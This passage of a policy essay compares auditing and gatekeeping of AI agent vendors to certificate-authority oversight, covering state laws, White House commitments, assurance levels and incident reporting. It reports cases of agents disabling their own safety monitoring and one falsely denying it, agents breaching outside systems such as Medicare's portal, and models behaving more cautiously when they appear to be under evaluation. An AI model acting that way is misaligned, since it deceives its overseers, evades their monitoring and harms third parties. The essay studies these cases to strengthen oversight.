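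Auditors also need access, and most outside evaluators currently get no more than ordinary users do. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors mainly need to talk to people. He said an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none.

The auditor must also be independent of the company and publish an opinion. The US government's testing arrangement shows what happens without publication. In June 2026 an executive order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a way for developers to give the government access to models up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The government then kept the rules private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).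 The Cato Institute (2026) objected that nobody outside knew who the evaluators were or whether they were competent, so the public would have to take the White House's and the companies' word for the result. This would give no real assurance to people worried about safety, and those worried about favouritism would suspect it whatever the decision.

An opinion can also turn out to be wrong or go out of date, so the auditor should have a duty to correct it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each finding should state the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. If an auditor had tested an agent with six tools and the vendor added a seventh, customers would learn that the finding no longer applied. The same duty should cover mistakes. An auditor who had approved a key ceremony like eMudhra's would have to withdraw the opinion publicly once someone recovered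 the keys.

### What state law requires

The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fall on frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, summarise their risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played in them. The law doesn't require anyone to hire an auditor. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state.

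According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment guide to the law (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the law lets companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence because they have much of the expertise, and it gives government bodies the power to check what they say. The guide adds that California still needs to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

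Illinois goes further and requires an audit. The Transparency Coalition describes it and three other measures that state lawmakers enacted in 2026:

| Law | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Have an independent audit every year, publish a safety framework and update it annually, and report on new or modified models before release |
| California SB 813 | A state agency | Convene working groups to set standards and procedures for auditors |
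| California AB 1405 | Auditors | Join a state register; nobody else may offer or carry out an AI audit |
| Virginia HB 797 | A legislative commission | Recommend how the state should license auditors, possibly in time for a bill in early 2027 |

SB 315 also regulates the auditor's access, how long records must be kept and what becomes public. But Illinois has ordered the audits while California and Virginia are still working out who is fit to perform them. Since several of the largest developers are based in California, California's register may in practice determine who can carry out audits for Illinois.

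All of this concerns frontier developers. A company that builds a purchasing agent on Claude or GPT would generally have no obligation to its customers under these audit rules, though it might benefit if its supplier passed an audit.

### What six companies promised the White House

The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord that Trump called "morally binding" but that set no dates. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors that oversees the other three.

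On 3 December, the administration's AI task force met the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic), and the White House published their commitments on X that evening. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the central commitment, that the companies will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. They are also to announce by that day how they will put technical controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have a board committee review its compliance by then.

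This gives the companies four weeks to hire an auditor, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditor has no deadline to finish. An auditor who starts work in early January may also have to wait until the end of the month for the standards to test the company against. The companies are supposed to monitor their models in certain "critical areas", but the government and the companies haven't fully defined these, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news item relaying Semafor's reporting.

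It is also unclear what the auditor will do. In Mascellino's summary of the September accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes the task as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The December statement refers to monitoring model safety. An auditor could assess controls by reading procedures and sampling records, much as auditors of certificate authorities do. The other two tasks require testing the models themselves, and the word "monitoring" suggests that the work would be ongoing.

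The December commitments don't require a company to publish the auditor's opinion, give the auditor any particular access or disclose the fee. A company could meet every deadline by hiring a friendly consultant for a short private review. It could also do much better, and the first contracts will show whether companies do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the September accord but described it to reporters as only "a start".

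### How hard the auditor looked

Two audits can reach the same verdict after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell customers how much work went into an audit. The table includes a WebTrust audit for comparison.

| Audit | Length | What the auditor sees | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebTrust | Every year, with no gap between the periods covered | Management's statement, procedures and controls | In use for certificate authorities |
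| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through its ordinary interface, with safety filters switched off where needed; some internal documents | Feasible; a few pilots |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Test logs, records of computing use and of decisions; staff in several departments | Expected to be ready by mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inner workings of all models, and any other area of concern | Not yet feasible in January 2026 |
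| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The company's systems, hardware and management in full | Not yet feasible in January 2026 |

They say one of the first AAL-1 audits was the evaluation group METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The White House commitments don't mention a level.

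At the two lower levels, an auditor may catch honest mistakes but would probably miss deliberate deception. Some of the worst certificate authority failures involved concealment. WoSign backdated certificates, and DigiNotar kept quiet about an intruder. The higher levels are meant to deal with deception, and AAL-4 is designed to detect it even when the company actively tries to mislead the auditor. Brundage and colleagues compare the assurance AAL-4 would give with the assurance needed for an international treaty.

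WebTrust doesn't fit neatly into any of these levels. It covers an organisation and its controls, which resembles AAL-2, but relies on management's own statement, which is closer to AAL-1. Its great advantage is that its criteria are published, so readers know what the authority had to satisfy. The AALs measure only how thoroughly the auditor looked, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. A vendor that advertised an "AAL-2 audit" without the findings would therefore tell its customers almost nothing about its safety.

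A more thorough audit might not have caught eMudhra's weak keys either, unless the auditor had thought to test them. Brundage and colleagues draw a similar lesson from penetration testing, in which companies pay friendly hackers to break into their systems. The hackers look for unexpected weaknesses and combine small ones instead of working through a checklist. An agent's auditor should likewise try to make the agent misbehave, as well as check that the vendor has tried to.

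### When the audited company pays

Certificate authorities pay their own auditors, and AI companies would normally do the same. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors missed enormous frauds, as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. The problem could be worse in AI auditing, because there are so few frontier developers that an auditor specialising in them might lose a fifth of its income by upsetting one.

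The Transparency Coalition has more faith in reputation, noting that auditing firms risk theirs on the opinions they give and that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But Enron's investors had already lost their money by then, and DigiNotar's bankruptcy also came too late to protect its victims.

As remedies, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait for a period before moving between an auditing firm and an AI company. They also propose that governments set up an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees accounting firms in the United States, with power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Finally, they call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits, so that auditors depend less on the companies they examine.

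Accounting has had many of these protections since the reforms that followed Enron, and Brundage and colleagues concede that it still struggles with conflicts of interest and with audits that follow procedure but miss the real problem. Using government inspectors would remove the commercial pressure, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments could hire enough experts or keep up with the technology, so they prefer private auditors under public supervision. The Cato Institute's complaint about secret evaluators suggests another reason for caution, since a government inspector who publishes nothing leaves outsiders no better informed than a private one.

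In an essay on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed a different arrangement, in which outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish what they find. This would solve most of the access problem. But Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo made the same point, saying that evaluators who have a desk, a badge and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends.

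Anthropic would also keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material from the findings, though not to remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that reserving this right already defeats the purpose, and Edwards expects companies to decide what to remove for political and commercial reasons. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a published description of a weakness can help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues would let companies publish a shortened version while the board, and in some cases a regulator, receives the whole report. Somebody outside the company could then tell whether a cut was honest. Entrust's blacked-out email was challenged in 2024 only because an outsider had seen the original.

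### When the auditor examines the wrong thing

A company that chooses what the auditor examines can pass honestly even if its worst problem is outside the audit. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. A developer usually runs many models at once, including customer-specific versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, so an audit of the best-known model may miss a riskier one. The developer might also protect its public service well but protect the files that hold the model's weights poorly. A thief who copied the weights could then run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor had approved.

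An agent can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm when it works for hours with tools that let it search, write files and send messages. An accurate report on the model could therefore still mislead the agent's customers.

They propose auditing the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and decision-making, and letting auditors choose their own methods and widen the inquiry if something looks wrong. At AAL-3, the auditor could examine any area of concern. In Chiodo's view, an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, and nobody can audit a role that is missing from it. Qualified people are scarce, so a wide audit may end up shallow.

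A narrow audit that states its limits plainly might be a better short-term use of limited staff. If the audit opinion named the exact version the auditor tested, a customer could at least use attestation to check whether the agent on sale was different.

### When the inspection ends

TURKTRUST passed its 2011 audit three months after issuing two dangerous certificates because it had already fixed the fault that produced them. AI companies change their products much faster. A vendor may change an agent's instructions, loosen a filter or send some requests to a different model at busy hours. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

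Under the proposal, auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, at intervals and again after a major release or serious incident. They would use software to watch fast-changing parts of the product continuously. This continuous monitoring resembles what monitors do with certificate logs, except that the auditor would need private access to the vendor's systems.

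Continuous access doesn't help if the model behaves differently for the auditor. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. When the user seemed to work for an AI laboratory, the models tended to answer more cautiously, and their reasoning was longer and more critical. The effects were small on average. But Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the user, so the change is harder to spot. He said the field doesn't really know how to solve this problem.

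Chiodo proposes observing the model when it doesn't appear to recognise a test. Auditors could do this by sampling real work, with customers' permission and some protection for their data. Steinhardt is sceptical of relying on random samples because they don't let anyone anticipate new problems. Samples show how an agent has behaved with real customers, while deliberate attacks can expose a rare failure before a customer encounters it. An auditor with time for only one method would miss much of what the other can find.

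### OpenAI's published incidents and the Medicare breach

Some failures will get past any audit, and customers then depend on the vendor to report them. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In June, one of its agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government didn't learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said its direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

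Other developers have reported similar events. Mascellino counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment, and Meta has disclosed a testing incident. A company that searches harder or publishes more will report more incidents, so OpenAI's longer list is not evidence that its agents are worse.

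The rules for certificate authorities are much stricter about what happens next.

| | Certificate authority | OpenAI's cases |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | A public report within 72 hours | About three months before Australia's government learned of the Medicare breach |
| Full account | Within 14 days, with causes and a dated plan for repairs | Largely at OpenAI's discretion |
| Questions from the public | An answer within seven days | No comparable duty |
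| Check on the number of cases | Anyone can search the logs for more faulty certificates | Outsiders can't search OpenAI's records |

The comparison in the first row is imperfect because an authority's 72 hours start when it becomes aware of the fault, while the three months run from the breach itself, which OpenAI may not have noticed at once. Even so, three months is twice as long as DigiNotar stayed silent after its staff found the false certificates.

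The duty to answer questions may matter as much as the deadlines. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases that OpenAI made public on 20 October. In both, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation, an admission that deserves some credit. A certificate authority in the same position would have an open public incident report, where strangers would ask every week what it had tried and whether similar faults existed elsewhere.

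Outsiders have one source of evidence that OpenAI doesn't control. When an agent attacks someone else's system, the victim has its own records, as Epoch AI did when agents probed its website. The victim can compare these with the vendor's account or publish before the vendor does. This works only if the victim notices the attack, and it can't work for the October cases, which happened entirely inside OpenAI.

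### Who has to hear about an AI incident

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's governor announced a 72-hour limit when signing that state's law in December 2025, which matches the deadline for a certificate authority's first report.

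The bigger difference is who can read the reports. Reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, and the public will get only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. Officials may act on a confidential report, but customers can't use it to choose a vendor, and other developers can't use it to look for the same fault in their own agents. A certificate authority, by contrast, must compare its fault with similar ones at other authorities, which it can do only because their reports are public.

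California's definition of an incident is also narrow. It mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, along with models that deceive their developer to escape its controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified, because its direct effects were minor. The October case in which an agent lied about the monitoring comes closer, but it would qualify only if it materially raised the risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI would make the initial judgement.

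Root programs treat any breach of the rules as an incident, even a harmless one. Aviation similarly reports near misses, which Brundage and colleagues describe as frequent early warnings of later failures. They add that such reporting works only when it is structurally independent and the people who report are safe from retaliation. Reporting harmless events also produces many trivial reports. For agents that take millions of actions a day, reporting every mistake would make the serious cases hard to find, so a sensible threshold would probably lie between reporting every mistake and reporting only those that cause harm. For example, any unauthorised entry into someone else's system could count, whether or not it did damage.

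Federal officials want AI companies to report incidents faster but have not yet made any rules. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government's task force took its first action after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. In October, the task force's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of those leaders, Emil Michael, will build a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

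Auditors could provide part of the missing check on the number of incidents. Root programs already ask the auditors of certificate authorities to do this. At AAL-2, an auditor of an AI company would see information on past incidents and could interview the staff who handled them. Companies that hire auditors this month could ask them to compare that information with the published cases and say publicly whether anything serious is missing.

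## Who could refuse an AI vendor that fails its checks?

An auditor who finds that an AI vendor hid a serious incident can publish the finding, but the vendor's agent will keep working. If a certificate authority hides one, Chrome, Safari and Firefox may stop trusting its certificates, and it would lose most of its business. No company has that much power over every AI agent, though several kinds of organisation have some.

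Browser makers can enforce their rules for four reasons. Their software stands between the authority and the user by default, so it checks every connection. It can test a certificate automatically. Refusing an authority causes little disruption, because its customers can get certificates elsewhere, often for free. And browser makers answer to their users more than to the authorities, which depend heavily on browsers, while no browser depends much on any single authority.

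| | Stands in the way by default | Tests automatically | Can refuse cheaply | Answers mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser makers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Users |
| Payment networks | Only when a registered agent pays | Identity; potentially spending limits | Mostly | Banks and shops |
| Cloud marketplaces | Only for sales they handle | Known flaws in some software | Yes, but they lose the commission | Buyers, sellers and their own sales teams |
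| Websites | Yes, if they can recognise the agent | Identity and some conduct | They may lose a sale | Their owners |
| Large and public buyers | Only inside their own organisation | Identity and permissions | Before they depend on the agent | Their own staff, clients or taxpayers |
| Insurers | No | No, they test at intervals | Yes | Their owners |
| The proposed standards body | No | Undecided | It has no known power to refuse | The AI companies that fund it |
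| Governments | Only where the law allows | No | No | Voters |

How disruptive a refusal would be also depends on the vendor. A shopping agent has many substitutes, but nearly all the products in the 2025 AI Agent Index run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Refusing one of those three would disable a large part of the market.

### Payment networks

For agents that buy things, a payment network is in the position most like a browser's. A vendor that wants its agent to pay through Visa's system for agents must register and then go through two test environments, and Visa must approve each move to the next stage. The customer approves a purchase instruction, and Visa checks the agent's signature before releasing a payment credential that stands in for the card number. The shop can also check the agent's signature, according to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*.

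These checks mainly establish who is behind the agent. When another company registers a vendor with Visa, it must supply the vendor's legal name, website, location and contact address, and either a tax number or a link to a merchant's bank. None of these details identifies the agent's model or version. Visa also mentions compliance and security requirements without describing them, so it may check more. In June 2026, Visa (2026) announced a directory of agents and merchants it has verified as legitimate. The "Agent Score" it launched at the same time rates shops' websites, not agents, on how easily agents can use them.

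Mastercard also verifies agents before they may transact, but its design could support checks on what they do afterwards. *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (Fourez, 2025) describes a record of the customer's intent that includes the cart, the spending limit and how long the permission lasts. If the company that wanted 20 chairs had registered its €2,500 limit this way, the network could have rejected the agent's €2,900 payment without assessing the agent itself.

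Card networks already police merchants' conduct. Visa charges the banks of shops with too much fraud or too many disputed payments, and it could apply a similar measure to agents. But it could count only the errors that customers noticed and disputed, and it would learn nothing about agents that don't handle payments, such as those that write software or answer patients' questions.

An agent can also avoid registration. If it works in the customer's own browser and uses a card already saved with the shop, the payment reaches the network as an ordinary one. The registered part of the market was still small in December 2025, when just over 20 agents and intermediary companies connected directly to Visa's system, according to TechInformed's *Visa opens one integration for AI agent payments*. Payment networks also earn more when agents buy more, and Visa would have to judge OpenAI, which is its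 partner.

### Websites that admit or block agents

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, keeps a list of approved bots and agents that works somewhat like a root store. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* requires operators to identify their agents honestly, for example with a cryptographic signature or a published list of network addresses. The agents must also follow a site's instructions to crawlers, keep their request rates reasonable and not evade blocks. Cloudflare removes a service if, for instance, its traffic doesn't match its stated purpose or it has unpatched vulnerabilities.

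This goes further than identity, but Cloudflare sees only the traffic, so it can't tell whether an agent ordered what its customer wanted. Cloudflare also warns that a website may trust an agent's operator without trusting everyone who uses the agent, and it is experimenting with passing on information about the user.

Amazon's web firewall uses the same kind of signature and has automatically allowed verified agents since November 2025, according to AWS (2025). An agent that doesn't identify itself is much harder to refuse, as Amazon found with its own shop.

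Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use Amazon's shop. Perplexity declined to add an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet's assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. An appeals court overturned the injunction on 4 August.

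The court's reasoning depended on how the assistant works. It takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for navigating the site. Because Perplexity never contacts Amazon's servers directly, the court held that the customer, not Perplexity, had "accessed" them. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the ruling leaves room for claims based on a site's terms of service, and that a court might treat an agent with more autonomy or a direct connection differently. The ruling was preliminary, but for now a website can't count on anti-hacking law to keep out an agent that a customer has chosen to use.

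That may be good for customers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* reports that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law. A shop that can refuse every unapproved agent could block dangerous agents, but it could also block agents that compare prices.

### Marketplaces, large buyers and insurers

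Cloud marketplaces can delist a vendor quickly, and AWS Marketplace has had a section for AI agents and tools since July 2025. Amazon scans container products (software packages that customers run themselves) for known vulnerabilities. A hosted agent runs on its vendor's servers, where these scans can't reach it. A delisted vendor could still sell to customers directly.

A large buyer has more control because it can block an agent on its own network. *AI Agent Trust*, from the certificate authority DigiCert, offers "passports" that record an agent's identity, its owner, the person accountable for it and the systems it may use. A checkpoint on the buyer's side compares each action with the passport and can end the session if something changes. This enforces the buyer's permissions automatically, but it doesn't prove that the agent is safe or that its vendor reported every incident.

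Buyers could demand that evidence in their contracts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* names finance, health care and life sciences as three of the largest purchasers of AI and says they should take the lead. If several large banks required public incident reports, vendors would probably supply them to smaller customers too. US federal agencies already share an approval program for cloud services, FedRAMP, which assesses a service's security controls before agencies use it and monitors them afterwards. FedRAMP was designed for cloud security, so its approval is little evidence that an agent will follow instructions. Any buyer loses leverage once its staff depend on the product.

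Insurers have a direct reason to care about conduct because they pay for the damage. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, links insurance to a standard for agents called AIUC-1, which combines an audit of the vendor's controls with repeated attempts to make the agent fail. This checks much more than identity. But an insurer can only refuse cover or charge more, and a vendor can operate without insurance unless its customers insist on it.

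### The standards body proposed by Demis Hassabis

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an AI standards body modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers. AI companies would fund it, and most of its board members would be independent. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before release to be tested for deception and for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers would have to pass them to release a model in the United States, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

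The law gives FINRA its power by requiring most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join. The plan that followed Hassabis's proposal has no such legal backing. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to create the body themselves, without government oversight, by early 2027. They had wanted federal involvement, but a draft executive order stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed new oversight. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) says Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea.

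The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would write rules for testing and incident reports and certify outside auditors. Its founders were still debating whether it should run its own tests, according to a Chinese report by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out its enforcement powers.

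Even a regulator with legal powers may fail to enforce its rules if the companies it regulates fund it. In *A FINRA for AI*, Kahn (2026) cites a former FINRA enforcement chief who said that some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than compliance. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted" but labelled none in the first year, although a consulting firm found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary rules but called for a precise timetable for making them compulsory.

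In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testing also needs common measurements, mandatory repairs and a clear division of responsibilities. The certificate system already divides responsibilities between the CA/Browser Forum, which writes common rules, and browser makers, which enforce them. An AI standards body could work without enforcement powers of its own if payment networks, Cloudflare and large buyers refused vendors that broke its rules. None of them has publicly promised to do so.

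### Governments

Governments can stop a vendor that everyone else tolerates, but the American government has used this power without settled rules. In June 2026 an export-control order froze Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to release GPT-5.6 first to partners vetted by the government, then released it publicly after testing with the Commerce Department. The government intervened in both cases because it feared what the models could do in cyberattacks, not because a vendor had broken a promise about an agent.

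The Trump administration's AI task force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). European officials have a clearer basis for action, because the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A government order also binds companies that would rather ignore a private standard. But withdrawing a major model would disrupt thousands of businesses, so governments are likely to keep that power for extreme cases and not use it against a vendor that always files its incident reports late.

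### Removing an agent in stages

A milder penalty would help with vendors like that. Chrome distrusted Entrust by refusing only certificates with log timestamps after a set date, and a payment network could likewise refuse only the versions of an agent logged after a set date.

Suppose a vendor logs each version of its purchasing agent, and the network approves that version for 90 days from the log date. The vendor repeatedly breaks promises to report incidents on time. On 1 March 2027, the network announces that it will refuse any version logged after 31 March.

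| Version | Logged | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 January | Works until its approval expires on 10 April |
| 9 | 20 March | Works until its approval expires on 18 June |
| 10 | 5 April | The network refuses it from the start |

No approval could last beyond 29 June, so customers would have almost four months from the announcement to find another agent. The vendor couldn't backdate version 10 without help from the log's operator, and a rule requiring receipts from two operators would make that help harder to get.

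Unlike the rules for certificates, these rules would need an exception for urgent software repairs. Suppose someone discovers in May that version 9 obeys commands hidden in web pages. The repaired version would have a new hash and log date, so the network would refuse it and leave customers with the flawed one until June. Under the exception, an outside reviewer could confirm that the vendor had changed nothing beyond the repair, and the repaired version would keep the 18 June expiry date. If the flaw were too dangerous to leave in place until a repair was ready, the network would have to block version 9 immediately, as Chrome blocked eMudhra's weak keys.

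The network would need these records:

- a log entry for each version, made before its first purchase, with hashes of the model, software, standing instructions and tool list
- attestation that the version making the purchase is the one in the log
- a public list of approved versions with their expiry dates
- a public file of the vendor's incidents, promises and missed deadlines

It would also need deadlines. The vendor could report incidents on the same timetable as certificate authorities. The network could give 30 days' notice of an ordinary removal and decide on urgent repairs within a day. If the vendor rents its model from another company, that supplier would have to promise to keep the old model available until the last approval expired. Otherwise the supplier could end the transition early by retiring the model.

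### When the gatekeeper has its own interests

A company that can refuse dangerous agents can also refuse competitors. Amazon runs a shop, sells its own shopping assistant and operates one of the largest cloud marketplaces. It may have had honest concerns about Comet, but the appeals court found its cybersecurity arguments unconvincing and its evidence of harm weak.

Small vendors can lose out even if nobody intends to exclude them. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* complains that Cloudflare's program requires a minimum volume of traffic and drops agents whose traffic goes quiet. A new agent that needs approval to attract users might not have enough traffic to get approved. Cloudflare's dashboard shows applicants that they were rejected but not why, though its support staff can give details. Entrust, by contrast, could read the whole case against it, which was public.

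Payment networks raise the same concern. TinyFish, which has a stake in the matter because it makes agents, warns that Visa's protocol makes a payment network the root of trust for a whole category of commerce. It expects such a gatekeeper to be very hard to replace once shops build their systems around it. The largest developers would help decide which models the planned standards body needs to test, and 李 reports fears that open-source developers would have little say.

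### Article 45 and the power of the state

European lawmakers faced a version of this problem when they revised eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identification. The dispute was over Article 45, which covers qualified website certificates. These certificates name the organisation behind a site as well as its domain, and certificate authorities need approval from a national supervisory body to issue them. In 2021 the European Commission proposed requiring browsers to recognise these certificates and display the organisation's name.

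Supporters argued that people have a right to know who runs a website. Chrome and Firefox had moved organisations' names out of the address bar in 2019, so site owners were paying for identity checks that few visitors saw. Supporters also objected that a few mostly American companies could reject an authority that European regulators had audited and approved.

Critics, including Mozilla and more than 500 researchers who signed an open letter in November 2023, feared that a government could approve an authority under its influence, then use it to impersonate a foreign mail service and read people's messages. The law would stop browser makers from removing that authority. The draft also barred browsers from adding requirements beyond the EU's. Critics thought this might prevent browsers from requiring the certificates to appear in public logs.

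The final text, Regulation 2024/1183, keeps the duties to recognise the certificates and display the names, as well as the ban on extra mandatory requirements. A new Article 45a lets a browser maker take precautionary measures if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or the integrity of particular certificates. The browser maker must notify the Commission, the supervisory body, the certificate's holder and the authority that issued it. If the supervisory body investigates and lets the certificate keep its qualified status, it asks the browser maker to end the measures.

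The recitals, which guide how courts read the law, add that browser makers remain free to secure connections with the technology they think best. One way to reconcile these provisions is for the site to secure its connection with an ordinary certificate that meets the browser's rules and use a linked qualified certificate to supply the organisation's name. A European technical standard supports this arrangement. If regulators and courts accept it as sufficient, the critics' worst fear will not come true, because a state-approved authority couldn't secure a connection without the browser maker's consent.

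If they don't, Article 45a would still cover emergencies like DigiNotar's break-in or eMudhra's weak keys. It fits Entrust's case badly, because Google removed Entrust for years of broken promises, not a security breach. Similarly, a law that made payment networks accept every agent approved by a national regulator would protect small vendors from arbitrary exclusion, but it would leave the network unable to act against a vendor that kept breaking its promises without yet causing a disaster. Lawmakers could deal with favouritism more directly by requiring the network to publish its reasons, apply the same conditions to its own partners and allow an independent appeal.

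## Where does the comparison with certificate authorities break down?

Even if a payment network published its reasons for refusing an agent and offered an independent appeal, it would still need good evidence before refusing one. Browser makers get their evidence from certificates, which are unusually easy to check. Agents differ from certificates in five important ways, two of which invalidate part of the comparison.

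| Certificates | Agents | Effect on the comparison | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make one narrow claim, which the domain's owner can recognise as false | "Safe" has no such owner and no agreed test | Defeats it for claims of general safety | Make narrower claims |
| Are public and never change | Work in private, with changing models, instructions and tools | Changes the design | Log each version and study sessions that users agree to share |
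| Do little harm when a browser refuses them | May act irreversibly before anyone objects | Changes the design | Check before the action |
| Come from nearly interchangeable authorities | Depend on a few leading vendors that are costly to replace | Changes the design and weakens the penalty | Remove vendors in stages, or refuse only risky uses |
| Stay the same under inspection | May behave differently in a test | Defeats one-off certification | Keep measuring real use, with power to withdraw approval |

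### Nobody owns the claim that an agent is safe

The comparison breaks down when a vendor advertises a safe agent, because nobody has an agreed test for showing that the claim is false. The customer, the shop and the people whose data the agent handles may each mean something different by "safe". By contrast, a bank can recognise a false certificate for its domain, and a company can tell when an agent has broken its spending limit.

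Anthropic has tried to make the claim more precise. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the argument about misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and another is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Critics can attack each claim separately, which is better than arguing over a single verdict. But these are claims about likelihood, so one counterexample rarely refutes them.

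In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a worse rating. But while anyone can see that a certificate lacks its timestamps, no outsider could have calculated when the risk rating should change.

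The best reply is to replace the general claim with narrower ones. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes an audit procedure that ends in a restricted claim instead of a general score. For example, a vendor might state that its purchasing agent, using a particular set of tools, exceeded the spending limit in two of 5,000 logged orders. Customers could compare that with their own orders.

Narrow claims can also leave out important risks. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. A purchasing agent could likewise stay within every spending limit and still leak customers' addresses.

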